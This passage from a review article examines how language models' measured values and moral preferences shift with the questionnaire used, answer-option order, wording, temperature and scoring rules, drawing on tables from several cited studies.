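| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Han and colleagues | Benevolence, universalism, self-direction, security, stimulation, hedonism, conformity, achievement, power, tradition |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Han and colleagues | Benevolence, self-direction, security, universalism, stimulation, conformity, hedonism, power, achievement, tradition |
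| Llama 3.1 8B | Rozen and colleagues, goal | Universalism, benevolence, self-direction, security, conformity, achievement, stimulation, hedonism, tradition, power |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rozen and colleagues, name | Self-direction, universalism, security, benevolence, conformity, achievement, stimulation, hedonism, tradition, power |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Han and colleagues | Tradition, self-direction, stimulation, conformity = hedonism, benevolence, universalism = security, power, achievement |
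| Llama 3.1 70B | Rozen and colleagues, goal | Benevolence, self-direction, universalism, achievement, security, stimulation, conformity, hedonism, tradition, power |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Rozen and colleagues, name | Self-direction, benevolence, universalism, achievement, security, stimulation, hedonism, conformity, tradition, power |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Han and colleagues | Self-direction, benevolence, universalism, conformity, security, tradition, power, hedonism, stimulation, achievement |
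| Llama 3.1 405B | Han and colleagues | Benevolence, universalism, self-direction, security, conformity, stimulation, hedonism, power, achievement, tradition |
| People in 49 cultural groups | Benchmark in Rozen and colleagues | Benevolence, self-direction, security, universalism, hedonism, achievement, stimulation, conformity, tradition, power |

### The ends of the ordering and the middle

Power ranks last in all six questionnaire rows. In the Value Portrait rows it ranks low but never last, and the lowest value is usually tradition or achievement. Universalism and benevolence both rank in the top four in all but two profiles, both from Value Portrait. Universalism ranks eighth for GPT-3.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, tradition ranks first, benevolence ranks sixth, and universalism is tied for seventh.

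The profiles for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 are nearly flat. Their ten scores span 0.23 and 0.33 points respectively on a six-point scale, compared with 1.39 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the scores are this close, a slight change in a few answers can reorder the whole profile. Han and colleagues found in several model families that smaller models distinguish less between the values.

The questionnaire results also include exceptions. When Rozen and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro answer under assigned names, the two kinds of benevolence ranked third and fifth of nineteen values at temperature 0, but thirteenth and twelfth at 0.7.

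Among the values in the middle of the ordering, achievement changes rank the most. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is fourth in both questionnaire rows and last on Value Portrait. Conformity ranks anywhere from fourth to ninth, and hedonism from fourth to tenth. The two prompts from Rozen and colleagues produce almost the same order for Llama 3.1 70B (ρ = 0.98), but the order from Han and colleagues correlates with them at 0.55 and 0.52. For the 8B model, the two questionnaire orders correlate at 0.94 with each other and at about zero with Value Portrait. The three GPT-4o snapshots, all measured on Value Portrait, correlate with one another at between 0.92 and 0.96. In these data, therefore, changing the instrument reorders a profile more than changing the snapshot does.

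The ranking of the two Llama models also conflicts. The 8B model scores higher on universalism and lower on power than the 70B model under both of Rozen and colleagues' prompts, and the reverse is true on Value Portrait. Two models can switch places easily, so this is weak evidence on its own. The 70B model may also differ slightly between the studies, since Han and colleagues ran a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits.

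As with care and fairness, people share most of the recurring pattern. In the human benchmark, benevolence ranks first and power last, and GPT-4's order in the "name" row is nearly identical. Comparing a model's scores with human scores therefore tells readers more about the model than the pattern alone. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues and Rozen and colleagues used the same benchmark, a pooled sample of 53,472 people. In the August 2023 data, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that all four models gave more weight than people do to universalism and self-direction, and less to achievement, power and security. The next table gives the matching centred scores from Rozen and colleagues.

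| | Universalism | Self-direction | Achievement | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −1.37 |
| GPT-4, goal | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.31 | −2.03 |
| GPT-4, name | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.56 | −2.71 |

The results for universalism and power clearly recur, and self-direction is slightly above the human figure. The low scores for achievement and security don't recur, since GPT-4 matches people on achievement under both prompts and equals or exceeds them on security. A model may well describe the personality its makers wanted as unambitious, yet rate ambition much as people do when it answers as "Ms." with a surname.

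The November 2023 repeat agrees with the August results on universalism, self-direction and power, and adds tradition to the values that the models rated below the human benchmark. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues chose these four values in advance because of the earlier results, so the lack of a headline finding on achievement or security is not a failed replication.

A comparison of two halves of each model's runs gave 95 percent limits of agreement from −0.67 to +0.92 for the average of all 57 ratings, so two runs of the same model could differ by most of a point in overall level. Centring removes this difference, which helps explain why centred PVQ profiles can look steadier than the raw answers.

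ChatGPT-4o also gave higher ratings overall than the other two models in Segerer's data. Segerer's regression has a separate term for each model's general tendency to give high ratings, which partly substitutes for centring. Benevolence and universalism together still scored well above the group containing self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Power and achievement together scored below that group, but the 95 percent interval for this difference includes zero. DeepSeek was an exception, rating power and achievement much lower than the other models did. Its written reasons, which include "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions", suggest that a low power score can reflect a refusal to claim any ambitions rather than a view that power is unimportant.

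### Human-like structure under some prompts only

The GPT-4 and Llama value rankings from Rozen and colleagues come from runs in which the model played the role of a person. With the basic prompt, which contains only the questionnaire instructions, GPT-4's ranking had a very low correlation with the human ranking. Many other combinations of model and prompt had correlations with the human ranking above 0.8.

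To compare the structure of a model's values with the human one, Rozen and colleagues correlated every pair of the nineteen values across the 300 questionnaires for each prompt. They then placed the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated values lie close together. In human data, this map is roughly Schwartz's circle. They rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the remaining squared distances, so a perfect fit scores 0.

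| Prompt | Instruction to the model | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Complete the questionnaire | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Names | Answer as a person with this title and surname | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Demographic | Answer as a person of this age, gender, job and hobby | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Generated persona | Answer as this character, which the model wrote earlier | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
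| Value Anchor | Answer as a person with this goal, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

These figures are for temperature 0. The basic prompt fits worst for all three models, partly because repeated runs of one model don't differ in the way that people do, as in the comparison of GPT-4's questionnaire and vignette answers. Some models hardly varied at all. But Rozen and colleagues also found that models sometimes rated items about the same value inconsistently, which a lack of variation between runs can't explain.

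The Value Anchor prompt supplies the missing differences by giving each run a stated value. A high score for that value is expected, since the model has just read a description of it. Scores for the other eighteen values fall steadily with distance from the stated value around the circle and are lowest on the opposite side, in a curve close to a sine wave. Every model except Google's Gemma 2 9B showed this pattern consistently. The models have evidently learned which values tend to go together in people. The experiment does not show which values a model favours when nobody assigns it a persona.

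Personas that produce human-like results on questionnaires may not do so on other tests. Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer Value Portrait as a man or as a woman, and the male persona scored 0.58 higher on tradition. By contrast, in a survey of 37,498 Europeans, women scored 0.11 higher than men on tradition.

### Questionnaires compared with realistic situations

Two studies measured the same models in several ways, though neither includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models the 40-item and 21-item PVQ. They then presented the Value Portrait questions and, without asking the models to rate or describe themselves, computed the probability each model assigned to each ready-made reply. A model that assigns high probability to the replies linked with benevolence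 gets a high benevolence score.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 configurations of open models, including the older Llama 3 8B. Besides the 40-item PVQ, they used 5,144 situations from four collections. Each model rated possible replies one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Other language models then identified the values in each answer.

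The table gives the typical rank correlation between two profiles of the same model. The figures from Song and colleagues are means over the models, and those from Chetvergov and colleagues are medians.

| Two profiles of one model | Study | Models | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-item PVQ and 21-item PVQ | Song and colleagues | 8 | 0.74 |
| 40-item PVQ and probability of replies | Song and colleagues | 8 | 0.31 |
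| 21-item PVQ and probability of replies | Song and colleagues | 8 | 0.28 |
| Rating replies and choosing between them | Chetvergov and colleagues | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choosing between replies and free text | Chetvergov and colleagues | 23 | 0.50 |
| Rating replies and free text | Chetvergov and colleagues | 18 | 0.44 |
| 40-item PVQ and free text | Chetvergov and colleagues | 14 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the same team gave two versions of the PVQ to the same models. The results agree at 0.74 on average, but at only 0.42 for GPT-OSS 20B, one of OpenAI's open models. These figures are a realistic upper limit on agreement between two papers that use different versions of the PVQ.

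The lowest figure, 0.04 (0.0367 before rounding), covers only the 14 configurations for which Chetvergov and colleagues had both profiles. The correlations range from −0.18 to 0.46, and eight of the 14 are positive. Correlations between unrelated rankings of ten values would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the two sets of profiles appear unrelated.

The models' behaviour carries over from one task to the next, even though the value labels mostly don't. In the ten configurations that passed all of the study's checks, the model later chose the reply it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time. All 17 configurations with enough valid data preferred their own earlier answer to the ready-made ones.

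The labels depend heavily on the software that assigns them. On average, universalism ranks second on the questionnaire and ninth in free text. The main scoring method found no values in almost half of the free answers and detected universalism in only 4.5 percent, although nearly all of those supported it. A second method, which records whether a value is present but not whether the answer supports it, ranks universalism first on the same answers. A correlation near zero could therefore come from the scoring as well as from the models.

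The rankings also depend on the situations presented. Security ranks first in the free answers about AI risks, and conformity ranks first in those about everyday dilemmas. Conformity is ninth on the questionnaire but in the top three in every situation-based format. Many of the situations involve duties to other people, whereas a PVQ item on conformity might describe someone who never wants to annoy anyone. A model could recommend keeping a promise and still deny being like that person.

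In one example from the study, GLM-4.7 favored different advice about a situation involving divorce depending on the task. It gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network, but chose a different reply when it had to pick between pairs. Its own answer recommended consulting a divorce attorney and making a plan. These responses are compatible, since a person might reasonably endorse all three pieces of advice.

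The probability method used by Song and colleagues avoids software that labels free text, but its scores depend on reply length. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, so longer replies score lower whatever they recommend. The probability profiles still differed from the questionnaire profiles when the researchers averaged the log-probabilities instead. In all eight models, the probability method ranks power higher and hedonism lower than the 40-item PVQ does. Both shifts could come from the replies used, because every model was given the same set and a value's score depends partly on which questions its replies answer.

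Song and colleagues and Han and colleagues also rely on links between replies and values, and some of those links look strange. For example, when someone asks what to do about loneliness, the suggestion to contact family, old friends or colleagues counts towards achievement and power, and against benevolence. Han and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values with about 46 raters each. Of the 5,200 correlations, 549 were above 0.3 or below −0.3. About 220 would be that strong by chance even if no reply had a real link to any value, so a sizeable minority of the links may be accidental.

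At least some of these links are not due to chance, however. Song and colleagues estimated the links from four-fifths of the human raters and tested them on the remaining fifth, who identified more with the replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. The questionnaire therefore predicts which realistic replies people identify with, so the weak correspondence in language models needs another explanation.

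Song and colleagues suggest that it is obvious what PVQ items measure. An item about a man who wants to "be in charge and tell others what to do" is plainly about power, and a model trained to be agreeable can recognise this and give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers reworded items to make this less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Giving the models demographic personas shifted their questionnaire answers in the directions seen in people but had no such effect on the probabilities of realistic replies.

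### Comparing papers that use different instruments

In the 2023 questionnaire data, GPT-3.5 scored above the human benchmark on universalism, while Value Portrait ranks universalism eighth of the ten values and slightly below the model's average. The two papers differ in their items, the question put to the model, and probably the version of GPT-3.5 tested. Given how weakly the two kinds of instrument agree within a single model, this difference is no larger than one would expect from the instruments alone. It is therefore not evidence that either result fails to reproduce or that GPT-3.5 changed.

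When a questionnaire and a scenario test both rank benevolence near the top, they may agree because most models endorse helpful replies in almost any format. Agreement on the middle-ranked values would be more convincing, since models and people differ more on those.

Few papers report how consistent their instrument's results are across repeated runs. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring values or cultural orientation in language models and found consistency statistics for three. Without these statistics, a correlation of 0.55 between two papers' results could mean that their instruments measure different things, or that one instrument ranks the values differently each time.

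## Experiments that change the wording, order or layout of the questions

When researchers keep the model fixed and change only the prompt template, average ratings can move by a fifth of the scale and the model's stated political leaning can flip. Broad preferences, such as ranking fairness above loyalty or saving people before pets, stay the same more often, at least in larger models. Rewording a question usually changes the results less than reordering or relabelling its answer options.

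### Reversing the answer options

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tried to repeat a well-known survey on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The survey asks people to place their politics on a seven-point scale, then to rate how relevant 15 considerations, three for each moral foundation, are to right and wrong. In 1,030 runs at temperature 1, the model called itself strongly conservative 99.6 percent of the time, which left no liberals to compare. When the researchers reversed the order of the political options and ran the survey another 1,030 times, the model called itself strongly liberal 99.3 percent of the time, so in both orders it almost always chose the last option.

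The foundation scores barely moved:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, "strongly conservative" runs | 3.84 | 4.26 | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.07 |
| Model, "strongly liberal" runs | 4.02 | 4.33 | 2.10 | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Human conservatives | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Human liberals | 3.93 | 4.04 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.44 |

The model ranks the foundations in the same order in both conditions, and its scores differ by only 0.12 on average. Most of the shifts go in the direction the politics it had declared would suggest. Park and colleagues think the model adjusted its later answers to match the political label it had already given.

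They describe the foundations as right-leaning in both conditions because the scores have a smaller total absolute difference from those of human conservatives than from those of moderates or liberals. This label is less certain than the scores themselves. It depends on authority and purity, since the model's loyalty score is about as low as a human liberal's. It also changes with the distance measure. Under Euclidean distance, which gives large gaps more weight, the "strongly liberal" runs are closest to moderates, though only slightly (1.499 versus 1.505).

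The experiment also tested the foundation scores only indirectly, because the researchers reversed the political options but not the scale for the 15 moral items. The results therefore show that the moral ratings hardly depend on the preceding political answer, but they don't show whether reversing the moral scale would change those ratings.

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave the questionnaire to six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used both the ordinary scale, with 1 as the lowest rating, and a reversed scale, with 1 as the highest. The two unscored control items served as an attention check. Qwen3-8B had a 99 percent chance of passing on the ordinary scale and 30 percent on the reversed one, as one would expect if it responded to the digits and ignored their meaning. Three other models failed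 even on the ordinary scale.

Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed both times, but their profiles still changed. Andersen and Dichas measured each model's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average Norwegian. This measure accounts for how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations correlate. Reversing the scale's numbering reduced it from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. In unsquared distance, both models moved almost 30 percent closer to the human average.

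Smaller edits had less effect, and the order of the foundations stayed the same across four wordings of the cue before the answer. Layout mattered more. The three Qwen models gave no usable answers when the researchers put many items in one prompt.

Reversing the order of the answer options can shift scores while largely preserving the ranking of models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards the options listed later. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, average scores under the two orders correlated across models at 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for open ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five templates that differed in framing, labels or option order. A template with the order reversed disagreed most with the others in all three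 instruction-tuned models tested.

A question's content can still affect the answer more than the order of its options does. Park and colleagues found nine questions to which text-davinci-003 gave the same answer in at least 99 percent of runs, and six of those answers held up when the options were reversed. Two of the nine questions concerned a company chairman whose decision has a side effect. When the effect was harmful, the model assigned "a lot of blame" in every run with the original order and in 94 percent of runs with the reversed order. When the effect was helpful, it assigned "a lot of praise" in 99 percent of runs with the original order, but chose "no praise" in 96 percent with the reversed order. Although both questions used seven-point scales, the model's tendency to choose the last option changed its usual answer only when the effect was helpful.

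### Self-driving cars and two labels

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined Takemoto's study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In each dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and the model must choose which of two groups dies. The options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto reported that most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

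Oh and Demberg first repeated the procedure on Llama 2 7B with the same settings and 50,000 scenarios, and got virtually identical results. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

If each characteristic appears equally often under both labels, a model that always picks the same label should show no preference. Takemoto's scenarios lacked this balance, because the option that saved the larger group was Case 1 in 6,256 of them and Case 2 in 2,086. A model that always chose Case 1 would save the larger group 75 percent of the time, and one that always chose Case 2 would save it 25 percent of the time. Either result would recur in every replication that used the same scenarios.

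This imbalance explains the results with letters better than it explains the original ones. With the original "Case" labels, Llama 2 chose the first option in only 53 percent of its valid answers. If that tendency was equally strong in every kind of scenario, it would raise how often the model saved the larger group from 50 to 51.5 percent.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed several preferences, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported. The researchers also tested four open models with eight versions of the prompt, each with both kinds of label. In these versions, they swapped the labels or the scenarios, changed the separators, turned an instruction into a question, asked what was better "for you", or told the model never to begin with "I".

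As a control, Oh and Demberg added easy questions in which one option killed people and the other spared them. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, letters | Same answer to all 16 prompts | Easy questions correct on all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8 | 57.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 41.3 | 0.01 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1 | 41.6 | 1.3 | 22.9 |
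| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4 | 25.4 | 12.6 | 64.5 |

Agreement across all 16 prompts is a strict requirement. Llama 3.1 70B answered 99 percent of the easy questions correctly with "Case" labels and 94 percent with letters, so it could do the task, but it answered only 64.5 percent of them correctly under all 16 prompts.

The researchers also tested each characteristic with about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that characteristic. They counted a choice as flipped unless the model gave the same answer to the original prompt and to both label styles of a variant. Llama 3.1 70B flipped in 16 percent of choices between people and pets, 22 percent of choices between larger and smaller groups, 59 percent of choices for age and fitness, and 70 percent for gender. Random choices would flip 75 percent of the time under this rule, so the model's choices between men and women were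 close to random. But a model with no preference between the sexes would also produce that result, so it is weak evidence of a failure in moral reasoning.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That is fair for the small models and for preferences about age, fitness and gender, but too sweeping for Takemoto's two broadest findings, which held up fairly well in Llama 3.1 70B. Oh and Demberg tested the 16 prompts only on open models, so how well GPT-4's preferences would hold up is unknown.

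### The trolley problem with new wording

The second replication tests a claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, is more utilitarian than GPT-4o. "Utilitarian" here means willing to sacrifice one person to save several, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path.

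In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) first ran the original prompts on the same GPT-4o snapshot and on GPT-4o mini, as well as on the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. With 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma, the reasoning models again answered yes more often than GPT-4o.

Himmelreich then tried three new prompts. One reversed the order of "Yes or No", one described the scenario instead of just naming it, and one asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of asking "Should I". The table gives the percentage of yes answers in 100 requests per prompt.

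| Dilemma and model | Original | Order reversed | Scenario described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
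| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's low score on the trolley question did not hold when the prompt was reworded. With the original wording, it refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of requests, so the low score mostly reflected non-answers. When the prompt described the scenario, it said yes every time. The "permissible" version is a weaker test, because someone can think an act is permissible and still not recommend it, without contradiction.

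Himmelreich finds that the footbridge result holds only in part. Both reasoning models said yes more often than GPT-4o on all four prompts, although the gap was tiny on the first two, where they often refused. But GPT-4o mini said yes more often than both reasoning models on the original prompt and on the "permissible" one. The remaining difference may therefore have more to do with GPT-4o than with reasoning.

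GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to the trolley question even when Himmelreich's prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its near-perfect consistency on the trolley problem may therefore reflect only a tendency to answer "yes".

### When an answering habit looks like a value

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured response habits, such as favouring high numbers, in 56 models. They used questionnaires with reverse-worded items. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a model that favours high numbers agrees with both.

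Their model of an answer x is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the habit of answering high or low, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for direct items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. If D is a respondent's average answer to the direct items and R the average answer to the reverse-worded ones, the noise largely cancels, leaving D = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. The two unknowns are then

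θ = m + (D − R)/2 and b = (D + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model's neuroticism is a neutral 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, but it adds one point to every answer and so answers 4 to everything. It would score 4 on a questionnaire with only direct items and 2 on one with only reverse-worded items, which are scored as 6 minus the answer. Each score would be identical every time the test was repeated, so two teams using the same one-sided questionnaire would wrongly take their agreement as evidence of a trait.

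Across many respondents, differences in the trait move D and R in opposite directions, while differences in habit move them in the same direction. The covariance of D and R is therefore the variance of b minus the variance of θ. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to the models at temperature 0 and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For the five traits, the correlation between D and R ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations in models stayed positive without them.

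The pattern also affects how consistent an instrument appears. Across 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking, the average correlation between items fell steeply as the share of reverse-worded items rose (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Cronbach's α was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no such items, but the average correlation fell to about zero on balanced instruments. Flipping the whole answer scale did not remove the pattern.

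A positive correlation can appear even when models respond to what the items say. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally calm, slight differences in habit would produce one. The estimated size of the habit is better evidence of whether models ignore the items. It averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, against 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary group included GPT-5.4 and Claude models tested in spring 2026, so the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

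Some models leaned towards low answers and others towards high ones, and Meyer and colleagues found each model's leaning fairly stable within a questionnaire. So the habit is also not simply a tendency to agree, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the effect of acquiescence in human surveys at around 10 percent.

They did not test value questionnaires, but the MFQ-30 and the PVQ look vulnerable to a habit of giving high numbers because neither has reverse-worded items. The simplest assumption is that the habit adds the same amount to every answer, in which case centring would remove it. But it would still distort uncentred levels, comparisons with human averages, and rankings of models on a single value. A ranking on loyalty, for example, could partly reflect how readily each model gives high numbers. A uniform shift could not explain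 a large gap between care and loyalty within one model, such as the one Costa and colleagues found for GPT-4.1.

### Consistency across paraphrases

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, including about five paraphrases of each question and translations between four languages, and tested GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, both across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. For the human comparison, 81 people answered the paraphrases and 84 answered the related questions.

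*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for paraphrases of the 62 statements in the Political Compass, an online political test, with models including GPT-5.2. Average answers to the original and reworded statements correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. A model that gave every statement the same rating could not produce these correlations, so the answers must depend on the content of the statements. However, the correlations would not show whether rewording raised or lowered all the answers by the same amount.

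These studies conflict less with the earlier ones than their conclusions suggest, partly because they changed less of each question. A paraphrase normally leaves the answer options, their labels and their order alone, so even a model that always answers (B) would pass the test. Moore and colleagues did see order preferences in smaller models such as Llama 2 7B, but not in the larger models they used for their main result. Prompts that assign a persona, such as those of Rozen and colleagues, change the most. They ask the model to answer as someone else, so a different profile is not a sign of unreliability.

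Consistency also depends on the topic. Moore and colleagues found Llama 3 70B almost perfectly consistent on women's rights but highly inconsistent on euthanasia, and more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. For GPT-4o the difference was only about 17 percent. People were also more consistent on some topics than on others. Oh and Demberg used deliberately hard dilemmas, and models answered their easy questions far more consistently.

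Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure changes in answers. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, using a measure that is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.46 for a complete reversal between two options. If a paraphrase moves a model from 60 percent "yes" to 40 percent, the measure is only about 0.07, even though the most likely answer has changed. Oh and Demberg counted whole answers sampled at temperature 0.6. If a model has an underlying 60–40 split, two runs of the same prompt at that temperature would give different answers about 45 percent of the time. Oh and Demberg's flip rates therefore include some ordinary randomness, and they do not report a rate for repeating the original prompt.

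The comparison with people has a similar flaw, because Moore and colleagues had probabilities for the models but only definite answers from their participants. An undecided person who switches from yes to no is therefore counted as reversing completely, while an undecided model is counted as changing only slightly.

Perfect stability is also an unrealistic standard. Human moral judgments shift with the order and wording of scenarios, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models that saw ordinary multiple-choice test questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of them. Some of the instability in value questionnaires is therefore not specific to values.

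A model's value profile can change even when its answers don't, because someone has to decide which value each answer expresses. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the priorities of 12 models from their decisions in clinical cases, and those decisions changed little under paraphrase. When the researchers had the cases relabelled for the values at stake, the top value stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two.

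## Sampling settings, repeated runs and discarded answers

Repeating a prompt on the same model at a low temperature usually changes an averaged foundation score by less than a tenth of a point, far less than a new template can. The choice of temperature, the rule for combining answers and the treatment of unusable replies can matter more, because they can shift a score in the same direction in every run.

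### From next-token scores to a rating

Before it answers, a language model gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If the answer must be a rating from 0 to 5 and zₙ is the logit of rating n, Costa and colleagues define the probability of that rating at temperature T as

pₙ(T) = exp(zₙ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T),

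where the sum covers all six ratings. A small T stretches the gaps between logits, so the top rating takes nearly all the probability. A large T shrinks the gaps and spreads the probability out.

In an invented questionnaire item, the ratings 0 to 5 have logits of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.0. The table gives the probability of each rating in percent.

| Temperature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
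|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 98.2 | 4.98 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 41.8 | 3.89 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 27.1 | 37.8 | 3.73 |

Costa and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.1, and Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-4 at 1.2. Between those two settings, the mean for this item falls by 1.25 points with the same model and prompt. More runs would not close the gap, because each study would converge on a different average.

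As the temperature rises, ratings move towards the middle of the scale. High care scores tend to fall and low purity scores tend to rise, so the profile looks flatter. The effect is small if the model puts most of its probability on one rating, and large if the probability is spread across several.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options, at temperature 0 and again at the vendor's recommended setting. No model's average shifted significantly on either of the study's two cultural dimensions, and the model rankings at the two settings correlated at 0.97 on one dimension and 0.99 on the other. But in the data from Rozen and colleagues, Gemini Pro's benevolence rankings fell sharply as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7.

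### Several scores from one set of probabilities

Researchers also get different scores from the same probabilities. Here are four rules applied to the invented item at temperature 1.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 5 |
| Average of many runs | 3.89 |
| Three likeliest ratings, each multiplied by its probability, then added | 3.67 |
| The same sum, divided by the combined probability of the three | 4.31 |

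The third rule, which Kirgis used for xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, can only lower a score, because it leaves out the less likely ratings. If the omitted ratings have a combined probability of 5 percent and average 2, the score drops by 0.1. Lower scores make a model look more lenient, so the rule may contribute to Kirgis's finding that OpenAI's models judge disloyalty leniently. It is unlikely to explain the whole finding, since xAI's models were scored the same way and stayed closer to the human average.

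Averaging ten queries, as Kirgis did for the other models, avoids this bias but is noisy. For the invented item, single answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, so a ten-run average has a standard error of about 0.4. Taking the most common answer gives a 5 whether the probability of that rating is 42 percent or 98 percent.

Costa and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their own probability-based calculations by including all six ratings and scaling their probabilities to add up to 1. OpenAI reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, so they gave any missing rating the lowest probability on that list. Setting the missing probabilities to almost zero instead made a negligible difference to their results.

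### How much ratings vary between runs

Costa and colleagues also made the largest measurement of run-to-run variation on the MFQ-30. They had each of 15 models answer the 30 items as 100 personas, ten times each at temperature 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They calculated the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each pairing of persona and item, averaged these standard deviations for each model, and defined the model's robustness, R, as 1 divided by that average.

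R ranges from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 33-fold difference. The average standard deviation on the 0-to-5 scale is 0.31 points for DeepSeek V3, 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 0.009 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

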